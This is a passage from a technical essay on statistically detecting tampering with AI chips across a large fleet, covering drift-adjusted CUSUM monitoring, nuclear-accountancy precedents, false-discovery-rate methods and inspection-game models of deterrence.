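The usual way to correct for ageing is an adaptive baseline, such as the average of the last two weeks, but this also gradually absorbs the effect of tampering. After a sudden shift of half a standard deviation, the score rises for a week while the baseline catches up. The score peaks at about 10.5 on average, below the threshold of 16, and then falls back. The monitor would probably miss a shift that it could have caught in about five days with an accurate fixed baseline.

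A 60-day average would detect that shift and still cope with the ageing. But a CUSUM tuned to half a standard deviation won't reliably detect a change of one standard deviation spread over more than twice the averaging window, so an attacker could defeat this one by spreading such a change over more than four months. Drilling into an enclosure is necessarily sudden, but someone falsifying a compute meter could reduce the reported figure a little each week.

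Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, faced an easier version of the same choice. They used a CUSUM to detect episodes in which several AI data centres working on one training job changed their power demand together. To remove slow changes in demand, they subtracted a moving average from the power readings at each substation. The averaging window must be longer than the episodes but shorter than the slow changes. The episodes last 10 to 30 seconds, so the team could use a 30-second window. Tampering can last for years, so a chip monitor has no similarly obvious window.

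One partial solution is to run two tests. The first compares each reading with a recent average to detect sudden changes. The second compares the reading with the value recorded when the chip was new, with enough tolerance for normal ageing. An attacker could still stay within that tolerance, so the designer has to decide how much hidden change is acceptable.

Temperature and workload change too quickly for a slow-moving baseline to follow. The monitor can record both and subtract their expected effect, or compare the chip with its neighbours, as inspectors do when they follow up an alarm. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted hardware failures in processors at ByteDance by comparing each processor with up to seven others on the same machine, running the same task at the same time.

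### Sequential tests in nuclear accountancy

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with a similar problem. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and its accountants compare the amount of plutonium that went in with the amount that came out or remains inside. The difference, called material unaccounted for, may come from measurement errors or gradual theft. In near-real-time accountancy, the accountants calculate this difference frequently and apply sequential tests to the results.

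*Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compares Wald's test, Page's test and a modified Page's test on the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one. Another comparison, *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, points out that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. A regulator of AI chips would likewise have to decide which patterns of tampering matter most before choosing a test.

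*Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant*, by Cobb, Dayem and Baker, describes week-long tests of the method on working equipment at a plant in South Carolina. Operators ran uranium solutions through the plutonium equipment, and the researchers staged diversions. The researchers relied mainly on process-control instruments rather than accounting instruments. A supplier of chip monitors could run similar trials by altering a few chips in a working cluster without telling the people watching the monitor when.

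Large plants remain difficult to monitor. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, Frey, Bakel and colleagues considered the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, the quantity that concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency. They found a low probability of detecting this loss at plants such as Rokkasho in Japan, even with the most optimistic near-real-time methods then in use. Detection was especially unlikely at the start of the process, where the figure for incoming plutonium comes from reactor calculations with fairly large uncertainties.

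Taking more balances doesn't reduce errors that all the balances share. Suppose a plant handles 5 tonnes of plutonium a year and its instruments have a constant error of 0.5%. The error in a year's total is 25 kg, three times the amount that matters, whether the accountants take 10 balances or 1,000. Similarly, taking more readings from a miscalibrated tamper sensor doesn't remove the calibration error.

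Successive balances are also correlated, because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. If the accountants overestimate that inventory, the first balance shows too little missing material and the next shows too much. In a thesis on a plant for reprocessing fast-reactor fuel, Annibal (1990) examined the effect of leaving this correlation out of a test.

The tolerable false-alarm rate is also much lower for a chip than for a plant. Designers in this field have worked with a false-alarm probability of 5% a year, so a plant might investigate one false alarm every 20 years. At the same rate per chip, the example fleet would produce about 50,000 false alarms a year.

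### Change detection on AI chips in service

Recent research on monitoring AI chips aims to detect hardware failures, not tampering, but it shows how the readings behave in practice. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied 28 processors for about a year at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. They distinguished gradual overheating from sudden failures in which a server stops detecting a processor. In the five sudden failures with complete records, the readings gave little or no warning, and the clearest sign was that data from the processor stopped arriving.

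They also tested detectors that could flag 1% of the ten-minute windows. Detectors that used only processor readings gave a median warning time of zero. When one of the detectors also used signs of trouble in the monitoring system, its average warning time rose from 20 minutes to 70. But the events to be predicted were unusual runs of temperature readings, not confirmed failures, so this is weak evidence of useful warning.

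A CUSUM that skips missing readings would overlook failures that show up only as missing readings. The designer can instead assign a likelihood ratio to each missed reply. If altered chips fail to answer four times as often as unaltered ones, each missed reply adds ln(4), or about 1.4 nats, to the running total. But a network outage would produce many missed replies in a row, and the monitor shouldn't count these as independent evidence.

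Sun and colleagues accumulated evidence more simply. Their system warns only if a processor's risk score is high in a set number of its most recent readings, and then suppresses repeat warnings for a time. For one type of memory fault, this persistence rule raised the share of correct warnings from 29% to 61%, but cut the share of faults detected from 69% to 42%.

Sun and colleagues then ran a version designed to raise few false alarms on more than 10,000 processors for a month. It raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them as hardware faults. Sun and colleagues don't report how many faults it missed. The system retrains on the latest 100 days of data, so a tamper monitor built this way might learn to treat a slow alteration as normal.

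For a tamper inspector, all 50 of those alerts would be false alarms, including the 40 that correctly identified a failing processor. If the same faults disturbed a tamper sensor at the same rate, the example fleet would have up to 60,000 false alarms a year. A calculation based on average run length omits these alarms because it assumes that an unaltered chip's readings never change.

Slow, lasting faults would be particularly troublesome. Lablup's analysis of a training cluster describes "fail-slow" faults, in which a component keeps working at reduced speed and may report no error. Lablup cites one finding that such slowdowns affected 59% of large training jobs in clusters of more than 10,000 processors, and another study that attributed most slowdowns to how software divided the work.

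If a lasting fault shifts the readings as much as tampering would, the CUSUM score keeps climbing until it crosses any threshold, so raising the threshold only delays the alarm. Inspectors therefore need a separate test to distinguish faults from tampering. *Guard* (2026) describes a similar approach to finding slow processors. Its system monitors thousands of processors during training and also tests machines offline, which reveals slow machines that standard stress tests often miss.

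## Testing a fleet of millions of chips at once

Each weekly sweep of the example fleet is a million separate tests, and a threshold that works for one test can fail badly for a million. Inspectors who want to avoid any false alarm will find about 76% of the altered chips in a sweep. If they accept that one alarm in ten is false, they will find about 90%. Both figures assume that readings from different chips vary independently, and a single bad firmware update or cooling failure would break that assumption.

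### P-values across a million chips

A p-value is the probability that an unaltered chip would give a reading at least as extreme as the one observed. If readings follow a normal curve, a reading two standard deviations above the average has a p-value of about 0.023. Researchers in many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. But by definition, 5% of unaltered chips fall below 0.05, so this convention would flag about 50,000 of them in one sweep, and only one alarm in 5,000 would come from a tampered chip.

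A low p-value isn't always evidence of tampering. With the sensor from the earlier worked case, which has a d′ of 6.03, a reading two standard deviations above the mean for unaltered chips is unusual for an unaltered chip, but about 450 times less probable for an altered one. The p-value doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from the distribution for unaltered chips. The advantage is that it can be calculated without knowing how an attack would change the readings.

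### Two ways to correct for many tests

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole sweep, which statisticians call the familywise error rate:

1. Choose an acceptable chance of at least one false alarm, such as 5%.
2. Divide it by the number of chips.
3. Flag every chip whose p-value is at or below the result.

This works no matter how the chips' readings are related, but it requires a very strict threshold. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

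Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many investigators can tolerate some errors if most of their findings are right. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are none. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a limit *q* for the false discovery rate, such as 10%.
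2. Sort the *m* chips from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Give the chip at rank *i* a limit of *i* × *q* ÷ *m*.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
5. Flag that chip and every chip with a smaller p-value.

Here is the procedure with *q* at 10% for ten chips with invented p-values. The last four, all above 0.3, miss their limits too.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
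|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No |

The fifth chip is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first five, including the fourth, which exceeded its own limit. At a threshold of 0.05, ten unaltered chips would produce 0.5 false alarms on average, which is 10% of the five alarms. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would apply a threshold of 0.01 to every chip and flag only the first.

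The choice of correction can change a practical conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial of two heart-attack treatments in 421 patients, which had made 15 comparisons and reported lower mortality with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni at 5% sets a threshold of 0.0033, so the mortality finding is not significant. The finding is significant under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at 5%, because it has the fourth-smallest p-value and the threshold at that rank is 0.013.

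### One sweep of the example fleet

The table applies the three rules to a million chips, ten of them altered, with the same sensor.

| Rule | p-value threshold | Altered chips found | False alarms per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional 5% | 5 in 100 | 10 | about 50,000 |
| Bonferroni, 5% chance of any false alarm | 5 in 100,000,000 | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% false discovery rate | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.0 | about 1 |

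With the Bonferroni correction, about one sweep in 20 would produce a false alarm. That might suit a response such as disabling chips, where even one error is serious. If an alarm only leads to an inspection, finding 1.4 more altered chips is well worth one wasted visit a week.

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold adjusts to the number of altered chips without anyone estimating the base rate. With 100 altered chips in the fleet, the threshold would loosen to about 1 in 93,000 and detect 96% of them.

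Somebody still has to justify choosing 10% as the limit. In the earlier worked case, where missing a tampered chip cost 1,000 times as much as a needless inspection, 89% of alarms were false at the threshold with the lowest total cost. A regulator who adopts 10% because statisticians often use it may be setting far too strict a limit.

### False discovery rate and the chance that an alarm is true

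In this sweep, a 10% false discovery rate corresponds to 90% of alarms being true, but this no longer holds when most sweeps contain no tampering. If no chip in the fleet has been altered, every alarm is false. The procedure can still keep the false discovery rate at 10% by raising no alarm in 90% of sweeps.

Suppose tamperers alter ten more chips a year and the weekly sweeps soon find them. About four in five sweeps would then contain no altered chip. The procedure would raise about seven false alarms and ten true ones a year, so about 40% of the alarms would be false, even though the rate for each sweep is 10%.

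An average over a list also hides differences between the chips on it. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, uses the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a case with one particular reading is a false alarm. It equals:

local false discovery rate = (share of unaltered chips × their density at the reading) ÷ density of all chips at the reading

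The density is the height of the distribution at that reading. Efron shows how to estimate the rate by counting. In a prostate cancer study that compared 6,033 genes, 17 genes fell in a narrow band of high scores where 2.68 would be expected by chance alone, so about 16% of them were probably false positives.

In the example fleet, a chip that only just reaches the 1-in-1,000,000 threshold has a local false discovery rate of 74%, so it is probably unaltered. A chip six standard deviations above the mean has a local rate of about 0.2%. Both would appear on the same list, which has an average false discovery rate of 10%. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, endorses a suggestion to use the average rate to choose the list and the local rate to grade the cases on it.

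Efron reports cases with a local rate of up to 20%. His reason, which he admits is subjective, is that higher values could waste investigators' time. In the example fleet, this cut-off would find 81% of altered chips, with about one false alarm every eight weeks. But with the costs in the earlier worked case, an inspection was worthwhile at any local rate below 99.9%.

### Checks that never end

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a monitoring programme has to act on this week's alarms before next week's readings arrive. Online procedures set each threshold using only past decisions. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, trace these procedures to a 2008 method called alpha-investing, in which the monitor starts with an error budget, uses part of it on every test and gets some back with each alarm.

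Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced a procedure called LORD. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, describe a later version of it through a simple condition:

sum of all thresholds used so far ÷ number of alarms so far ≤ *q*

The sum is the number of false alarms we would expect if every chip were unaltered. With *q* at 10% and a starting allowance of one alarm, one sweep at 1 in 10,000,000 per chip would use up the whole budget. Each alarm adds enough for one more sweep at that threshold.

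If tamperers alter ten chips a year and the monitor finds them all, about 11 alarms a year would allow 52 million checks at an average threshold of 1 in 47 million. Each weekly check would catch about 71% of altered chips, and the monitor would check the rest again the next week. This restores the 90% share of true alarms over the whole year, which separate weekly procedures failed to provide.

SAFFRON tries to use the budget more efficiently by estimating how much of it has gone to unaltered chips. An unaltered chip has a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, and an altered chip rarely does, so SAFFRON adds up the thresholds of only those tests with p-values above 0.5 and doubles the total. This helps when tampering is common. In the example fleet, almost all of the budget goes to unaltered chips, so the estimate is nearly the same as the sum of all the thresholds.

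Rare tampering creates a more serious problem because, without new alarms, the thresholds of LORD and SAFFRON shrink towards zero until the monitor can no longer detect anything. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) call this "alpha-death" in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*. In their simulations with anomalies three standard deviations from normal, LORD, SAFFRON and a related method lost nearly all their power as anomalies became rare.

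Their remedy gives old decisions less and less weight, which keeps the threshold above a fixed minimum. The guarantee then applies mainly to recent alarms. This is probably a good trade-off for a chip regulator, since a monitor that could no longer detect tampering after a year with few alarms would be dangerous.

BatchBH, a compromise between Benjamini–Hochberg and LORD, also suits a weekly sweep. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes it as a generalisation of both, reducing to Benjamini–Hochberg when there is only one batch and to LORD when each batch contains one test. The next table gives the conditions under which each method's guarantee holds. The conditions for the two batch methods are from *Online error control for platform trials* (2022).

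| Method | Decides after | Condition on unaltered chips' p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | A sweep | None on how they are related |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | A sweep | Independent of one another |
| LORD and SAFFRON | Each check | Independent of one another and of altered chips' p-values |
| BatchBH | Each sweep | Independent within and between sweeps |
| BatchPRDS | Each sweep | Positively related within a sweep, independent between sweeps |

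LORD and SAFFRON also need thresholds that never fall because of an earlier alarm. They control a modified rate, the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of alarms, under the weaker condition that each unaltered chip's p-value remains accurate whatever the monitor decided before. A chip with a failed fan would violate even this condition, because a false alarm last week makes another likely this week.

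All of these methods also need accurate p-values. Robertson and colleagues note that if p-values are too small by a limited factor, the online guarantees weaken by the same factor. In the earlier example of a sensor disturbed by failing fans, the true false-alarm rate was 58 times the calculated one, so a nominal limit of 10% would become 580%, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%.

### Faults that many chips share

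Suppose a cooling failure raises every reading at one data centre of 10,000 chips by three standard deviations. A fixed threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 would produce about 400 false alarms there. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag about 4,000 chips, including about 400 at unaffected data centres, because it counts false alarms as discoveries and loosens its threshold as discoveries increase.

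LORD has the same weakness over time. If a bad firmware update triggered 1,000 false alarms, the budget would grow enough to run a later sweep at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which would raise about 100 more. A designer could cap the threshold, or exclude a sudden cluster of alarms from the calculation while engineers investigate it.

Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately at each data centre would limit the effects of the cooling failure to the data centre where it happened. But each of the fleet's 100 data centres would then have a 10% chance of a false alarm in any week when it had no altered chips, so about ten would raise one every week.

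Production batches cause a less noticeable version of the problem. If 10,000 chips from one batch read two standard deviations high, they would add about 30 false alarms to every sweep at the 1-in-1,000,000 threshold. Because the batch is only 1% of the fleet, it would hardly change the fleet's average, so the monitor should compare each chip with others from its own batch.

A false discovery rate can be very low even when shared faults cause most alarms. In the earlier example of a bad firmware update, 53% of the alarms over 100 weeks were false, but the false discovery rate was only about 1% because it averages the weekly shares and all the false alarms came in one week. The modified rate would reveal the problem because it pools all the weeks. Robertson and colleagues also describe the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the false share ever passes a chosen limit, as useful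 when tests are strongly correlated.

Efron ran 1,000 simulations of 3,000 correlated tests, 300 of which tested real effects. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, an average of 9.1% of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's discoveries were false. The average was 3% in the 5% of runs where the scores were least spread out and 29% in the 5% where they were most spread out. An inspectorate could therefore measure the spread of the whole fleet's readings at each sweep and distrust the alarms when the spread is unusually wide.

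Some methods tolerate any relationship between tests. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains one called e-BH, which replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a score that can't be negative and averages at most 1 for an unaltered chip, such as the likelihood ratio of a reading. e-BH finds the largest *k* for which the *k* highest e-values are all at least *m* ÷ (*k* × *q*), then flags those *k* chips.

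In the example fleet at 10%, each chip on a list of ten would need a likelihood ratio of at least 1 million. The method would find about 75% of altered chips, compared with 90% for Benjamini–Hochberg and 76% for Bonferroni, so it has little advantage over Bonferroni here. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts the approach to endless streams with e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) notes that the original LORD and SAFFRON methods aren't valid under arbitrary dependence.

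E-values still require a good model of unaltered chips. The average e-value across unaltered chips, including those with cooling failures or firmware errors, must be at most 1. If the designer calculated the likelihood ratio from chips on a test bench where these faults didn't occur, the guarantee fails.

### Learning the normal range from the fleet

We can learn a lot about what unaltered chips look like from a fleet of a million chips. Efron's "empirical null" method fits a normal curve to the central peak of the readings and compares each reading with that curve instead of a theoretical one. This can correct for conditions that laboratory tests missed. If heat increased the standard deviation across the fleet by 10%, a threshold meant to give one false alarm per sweep would give about eight. Refitting the curve would restore the intended rate, provided the far tail still had a normal shape.

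The correction can be large. In a breast cancer data set, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% flagged 107 genes with the theoretical curve and none with the fitted one. In an HIV data set, switching to the fitted curve raised the number from 22 to 180. Efron warns that fitting the curve makes the estimated false discovery rates two or three times less precise near the point where decisions change.

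The method assumes that most readings near the centre come from unaltered chips, and Efron limits the altered share to 10%. Widespread tampering breaks this assumption. If an operator had altered all 10,000 chips at a data centre in the same way, a curve fitted to that data centre alone would be centred on the altered readings, so none of the chips would look unusual.

Comparing each chip with a narrow group of similar chips removes the effects of batch, firmware and cooling, but makes it easier for one operator to control most of the group. A regulator can limit this risk by grouping chips from the same batch across several operators, and by checking each data centre's average against those of the others.

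### Testing chips, racks, sites and operators

An inspectorate can also average the readings from each group of chips and test the averages. If the readings from *n* chips are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √*n*. A shift across a whole rack can therefore be detectable in the rack's average even when it is too small to notice on one chip. There are also fewer racks than chips to test.

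The table gives the chance of flagging at least one affected unit at each level. It assumes 100 chips per rack, 10,000 per site and 100,000 per operator, with a Bonferroni limit of 5% at each level.

| Tampering | By chip | By rack | By site | By operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, shifted by 6.03 standard deviations | 76% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Every chip in one rack, shifted by 1 | under 0.1% | nearly 100% | 1% | 1% |
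| 1,000 chips spread across one site, shifted by 0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 96% | 16% |
| 10,000 chips spread across one operator's sites, shifted by 0.15 | 0.1% | 1% | 31% | 98% |

No single level works for every pattern of tampering, so an inspectorate would want to test at several. With four levels, it could limit the chance of a false alarm to 1.25% at each, which would keep the total chance at or below 5%.

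Averaging removes independent noise but not shared faults. If a change in cooling raised every reading at a site by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, the site's average would move by five times its expected variation. The site test would almost certainly raise a false alarm, even though no single chip would look unusual.

Efron gives an example of how much correlation matters when testing a group. A set of 15 related genes had a high average score, with a p-value of 0.002 if the genes varied independently but 0.048 when the calculation preserved the correlations between them. For chips, the inspectorate would need to learn from past sweeps how much the averages of unaltered racks and sites vary.

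### Showing that some chips are altered without finding them

Identifying altered chips is harder than showing that the fleet contains some. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents a test for the easier problem, based on a story told by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud of finding 11 results significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

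Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many thresholds. For *N* chips and a p-value threshold *t*, the score is:

score = √*N* × (share of chips with p-values up to *t* − *t*) ÷ √(*t* × (1 − *t*))

The test takes the highest score over a range of thresholds, so it can detect a modest excess of unusual readings even when the number of altered chips and the size of the shift in their readings are unknown.

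A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), simulated a million tests in which one in 1,000 had a shift of two standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the scores were well separated from those of a million tests with no shift.

We can apply that simulation to a fleet with 1,000 subtly altered chips. Bonferroni at 5% and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would each find fewer than one of them per sweep on average. Counting all the chips with readings above 3.5 standard deviations would still reveal that tampering exists. We would expect about 233 such chips if none were altered, give or take 15, and the altered chips would add about 67, more than four times the normal variation. But only 22% of the roughly 300 chips above that threshold would be altered, so the count wouldn't identify them.

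The mathematician Ingster had earlier derived a detection boundary, the smallest shift that any test can detect for a given number of altered cases. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds whenever the shift is above that boundary. Both results are exact only as the number of tests grows without limit. For a million chips, the boundary is about 2.1 standard deviations if 100 chips are altered and 3.1 if ten are.

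Higher criticism has little advantage over checking the most extreme reading when tampering is extremely rare. In theory, the two work equally well when fewer than about 30 chips in a million are altered, and the example fleet has only ten. Higher criticism is more useful against someone who makes small changes to hundreds of chips.

A small error in the model of unaltered chips could produce the same evidence. If the true standard deviation were 2% higher than assumed, a fleet with no tampering would also have about 300 readings above the line instead of 233. In their review, Donoho and Jin cite work showing that the basic test can also perform poorly when results are strongly correlated. They describe a modified version that uses the correlations if they are known or accurately estimated.

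### What a treaty body and an export authority need to know

A treaty body first needs to know whether a state is tampering with its chips on a scale that matters. Evidence that some chips are altered could justify the next step in an agreed procedure, even if no single chip stands out. That evidence wouldn't be enough for an accusation, because the state could blame a change in cooling or a poor estimate of the noise.

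Random inspection could help distinguish tampering from shared faults. In the fleet with 1,000 altered chips, inspectors who opened ten randomly chosen chips from the 300 above the line would have a 92% chance of finding an altered one, assuming that opening a chip reveals the alteration. If they chose ten at random from the whole fleet, the chance would be 1%. If they opened 20 of the 300 and found only worn fans, shared faults would be a much more likely explanation.

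An export authority usually has to act against a particular exporter or owner, so it needs to identify specific chips. A limit on the false discovery rate suits routine inspections, while each chip's local false discovery rate is better for deciding whether to suspend a licence. Using higher criticism, the authority could learn that its sensors were missing a subtle form of tampering, but it would not know which owner to act against.

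## Setting thresholds when the tamperer reacts to them

A tamper alarm affects how common tampering is, because owners who expect inspectors to catch them have less reason to tamper. If an owner would lose three times as much by getting caught as they would gain from undetected tampering, a detection rate of about 25% makes compliance the better choice. An alarm that deterred everyone would produce only false alarms, so a low share of true alarms doesn't prove that the system is useless.

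The example fleet has so far assumed that the same number of people tamper with chips wherever the threshold is set. That assumption would be reasonable for accidental faults such as broken fans, but owners respond to incentives, so a regulator who raises the threshold to save on inspections may face more tampering the following year.

### From arms control to inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. The US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The violator acts at most once and can count the inspections, so an inspector who uses them up early leaves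 the remaining periods unguarded.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss and let the inspector announce a strategy in advance. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it can't respond by threatening to cheat.

Later work added false alarms. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir) models an inspector who aims to detect a violation quickly but can miss violations and raise false alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspectee can manipulate.

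*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir solve this kind of game in two steps. They first fix the false-alarm probability. The inspectee picks the violation hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test with the lowest miss probability against that violation. Repeating this for every false-alarm probability gives an ROC curve for the worst attack. The second step uses this curve to find the false-alarm probability the inspector will choose and how often the inspectee will cheat.

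If the owner knows the sensor's weaknesses, a regulator should use the detection rate for the attack the sensor detects worst, rather than the average rate in a test.

An inspectee can also choose how to spread a violation over time. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) models a nuclear operator who wants to divert a fixed amount of material over several accounting periods. If measurement errors are normally distributed and speed of detection doesn't matter, the inspector's best test adds up the missing material over all the periods. If there are two periods and both are measured equally well, the operator's best plan is to take half the material in each. A chip owner who falsifies a compute meter has a similar choice between a few large false reports and many small ones.

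### The deterrence condition

Let *d* now stand for what an owner gains from undetected tampering over a year, *b* for the cost of getting caught and *e* for the cost of a false accusation. Over the same year, α is the probability of a false alarm and β is the probability that inspectors miss real tampering. The owner's expected results are:

complying: −α × *e*

tampering: β × *d* − (1 − β) × *b*

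Complying is at least as good when:

β ≤ (*b* − α × *e*) ÷ (*b* + *d*)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition with different letters. Written in terms of detection, it requires a rate of at least (*d* + α × *e*) ÷ (*b* + *d*).

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish owners who comply. In the table, *d* is 10 and *b* is 30. In the last column, a false accusation hurts an owner as much as getting caught, which would happen if the regulator permanently disabled a chip after any alarm.

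| False-alarm probability | Detection needed if *e* = 5 | Detection needed if *e* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 26.3% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 62.5% |

If inspectors clear innocent owners quickly and cheaply, even a 50% chance of a false alarm raises the required detection rate only from about 25% to about 31%. Confirming alarms therefore helps deter tampering as well as saving visits, provided it doesn't clear too many altered chips. The required rate applies to the whole procedure, and the invented five-step sequence, which confirmed 64% of altered chips, would meet it here.

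The false-alarm probability must cover all of the owner's chips over the same period as the gain. If each weekly check of a chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the owner of a single chip has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The owner of 10,000 chips has a 41% chance even if the rate per check is 1 in 1,000,000.

### When the regulator doesn't know the payoffs

A regulator can set the penalty but can only guess at the tamperer's gain. The next table shows how much that guess matters for a million chips with the sensor from the earlier worked case (d′ = 6.03). In the table, each weekly check has to deter a week of tampering by itself, and the regulator chooses the highest threshold that still deters. The calculation leaves out the small effect of *e*.

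| Penalty ÷ gain | Detection needed | False alarms in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1 in about 1,900 years |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in about 23 years |
| 0.3 | 77% | about 3 a year |
| 0.1 | 91% | about 70 a year |
| 0.01 | 99% | about 5,600 a year |

The first two rows assume the normal curve holds much further into its tail than any test could confirm. The lower rows are more useful. A regulator who is unsure whether the penalty is three times the gain or a tenth of it can set the threshold for a tenth and accept about 70 false alarms a year.

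For an openly adversarial state, *b* is close to zero, so the required detection rate approaches 100%. Owners who still tamper despite the risk of being caught will be those with the most to gain, the least to fear or the best methods of evasion, so the sensor may detect their attacks less often than it detected the ones in its tests.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) acknowledge in *Inspection Games over Time* that inspectors can often estimate payoffs only roughly. In many of their games, the inspection schedule that works best against a violator also keeps an inspectee compliant when the penalty is high enough, so the inspector can use it without knowing whether the inspectee will violate or comply. But some of their results hold only if false alarms never occur, which no tamper sensor can guarantee.

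Owners decide whether to tamper based on the detection rate they expect. If inspectors would catch 90% of tamperers but owners expect them to catch 10%, an owner in the first example will still tamper. The regulator would then catch many owners who would not have tampered if they had known the true rate.

### How much tampering remains without a commitment

An inspector who decides afresh each week whether to check can't eliminate tampering. If no owner tampered, checking would waste money, so the inspector would stop, and tampering would become safe. If every owner tampered, the inspector would always check. Both sides therefore have to act unpredictably. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that their game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) in which the operator never cheats.

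The equilibrium tampering rate *t* is the one at which checking exactly pays for itself. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *v* the value of catching a tamperer, *D* the detection rate and *f* the inspector's cost from a false accusation. The expected net value of a check is:

*t* × *D* × *v* − (1 − *t*) × α × *f* − *c*

Setting this to zero and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (*c* + α × *f*) ÷ (*D* × *v* + α × *f*)

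This reduces to Avenhaus's result if checks cost nothing, and to Kolokoltsov and colleagues' result if false alarms never occur.

For example, suppose the inspector loses 1 for each check and 20 for each false accusation, and gains 100 for each catch. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm probability of 1%, the tampering rate is 1.2 ÷ 90.2, or 1.3%. With the owner's payoffs from the first example (*d* = 10, *b* = 30 and *e* = 5), the inspector checks 28% of the time, which leaves owners indifferent between tampering and complying.

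The owner's penalty doesn't appear in the formula for *t*. Doubling *b* from 30 to 60 leaves tampering at 1.3% and cuts the inspector's checks from 28% to 16%. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute this result to Tsebelis, who applied inspection games to crime and found that harsher penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. The result depends on the inspector checking less often when the penalty rises. A regulator whose checks run automatically every week wouldn't do that, so a harsher penalty would deter more owners.

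In the Avenhaus model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine, and the fines exactly cover the inspectors' costs. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of those costs. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. Chip owners who learn to predict inspections would have the same advantage.

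Equilibrium also limits how much a better sensor can raise the share of alarms that are true. If checks cost nothing, the odds that an alarm is true equal *f* ÷ *v*, whatever the sensor's error rates. With the values above, those odds are 20 to 100, so about 17% of alarms are true. A sensor with a tenth as many false alarms would leave that share at 17% but cut tampering from 0.22% to 0.022%.

### Announcing a policy and keeping to it

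The outcome changes if the inspector can make a binding promise to keep checking. It announces a test that satisfies the deterrence condition, and the owner then has no reason to tamper. In Avenhaus, the best announcement sets the false-alarm probability exactly where the owner is indifferent between tampering and complying, because a lower threshold would only add false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir note that a slightly lower threshold would make the owner strictly prefer to comply. A regulator unsure of its figures would want that margin.

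The inspector does better by announcing its strategy and committing to it than in the equilibrium without a commitment, because violations stop. The owner does equally well in both cases. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that announcing makes no difference in a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. It can matter a great deal when false alarms occur, since they hurt both sides.

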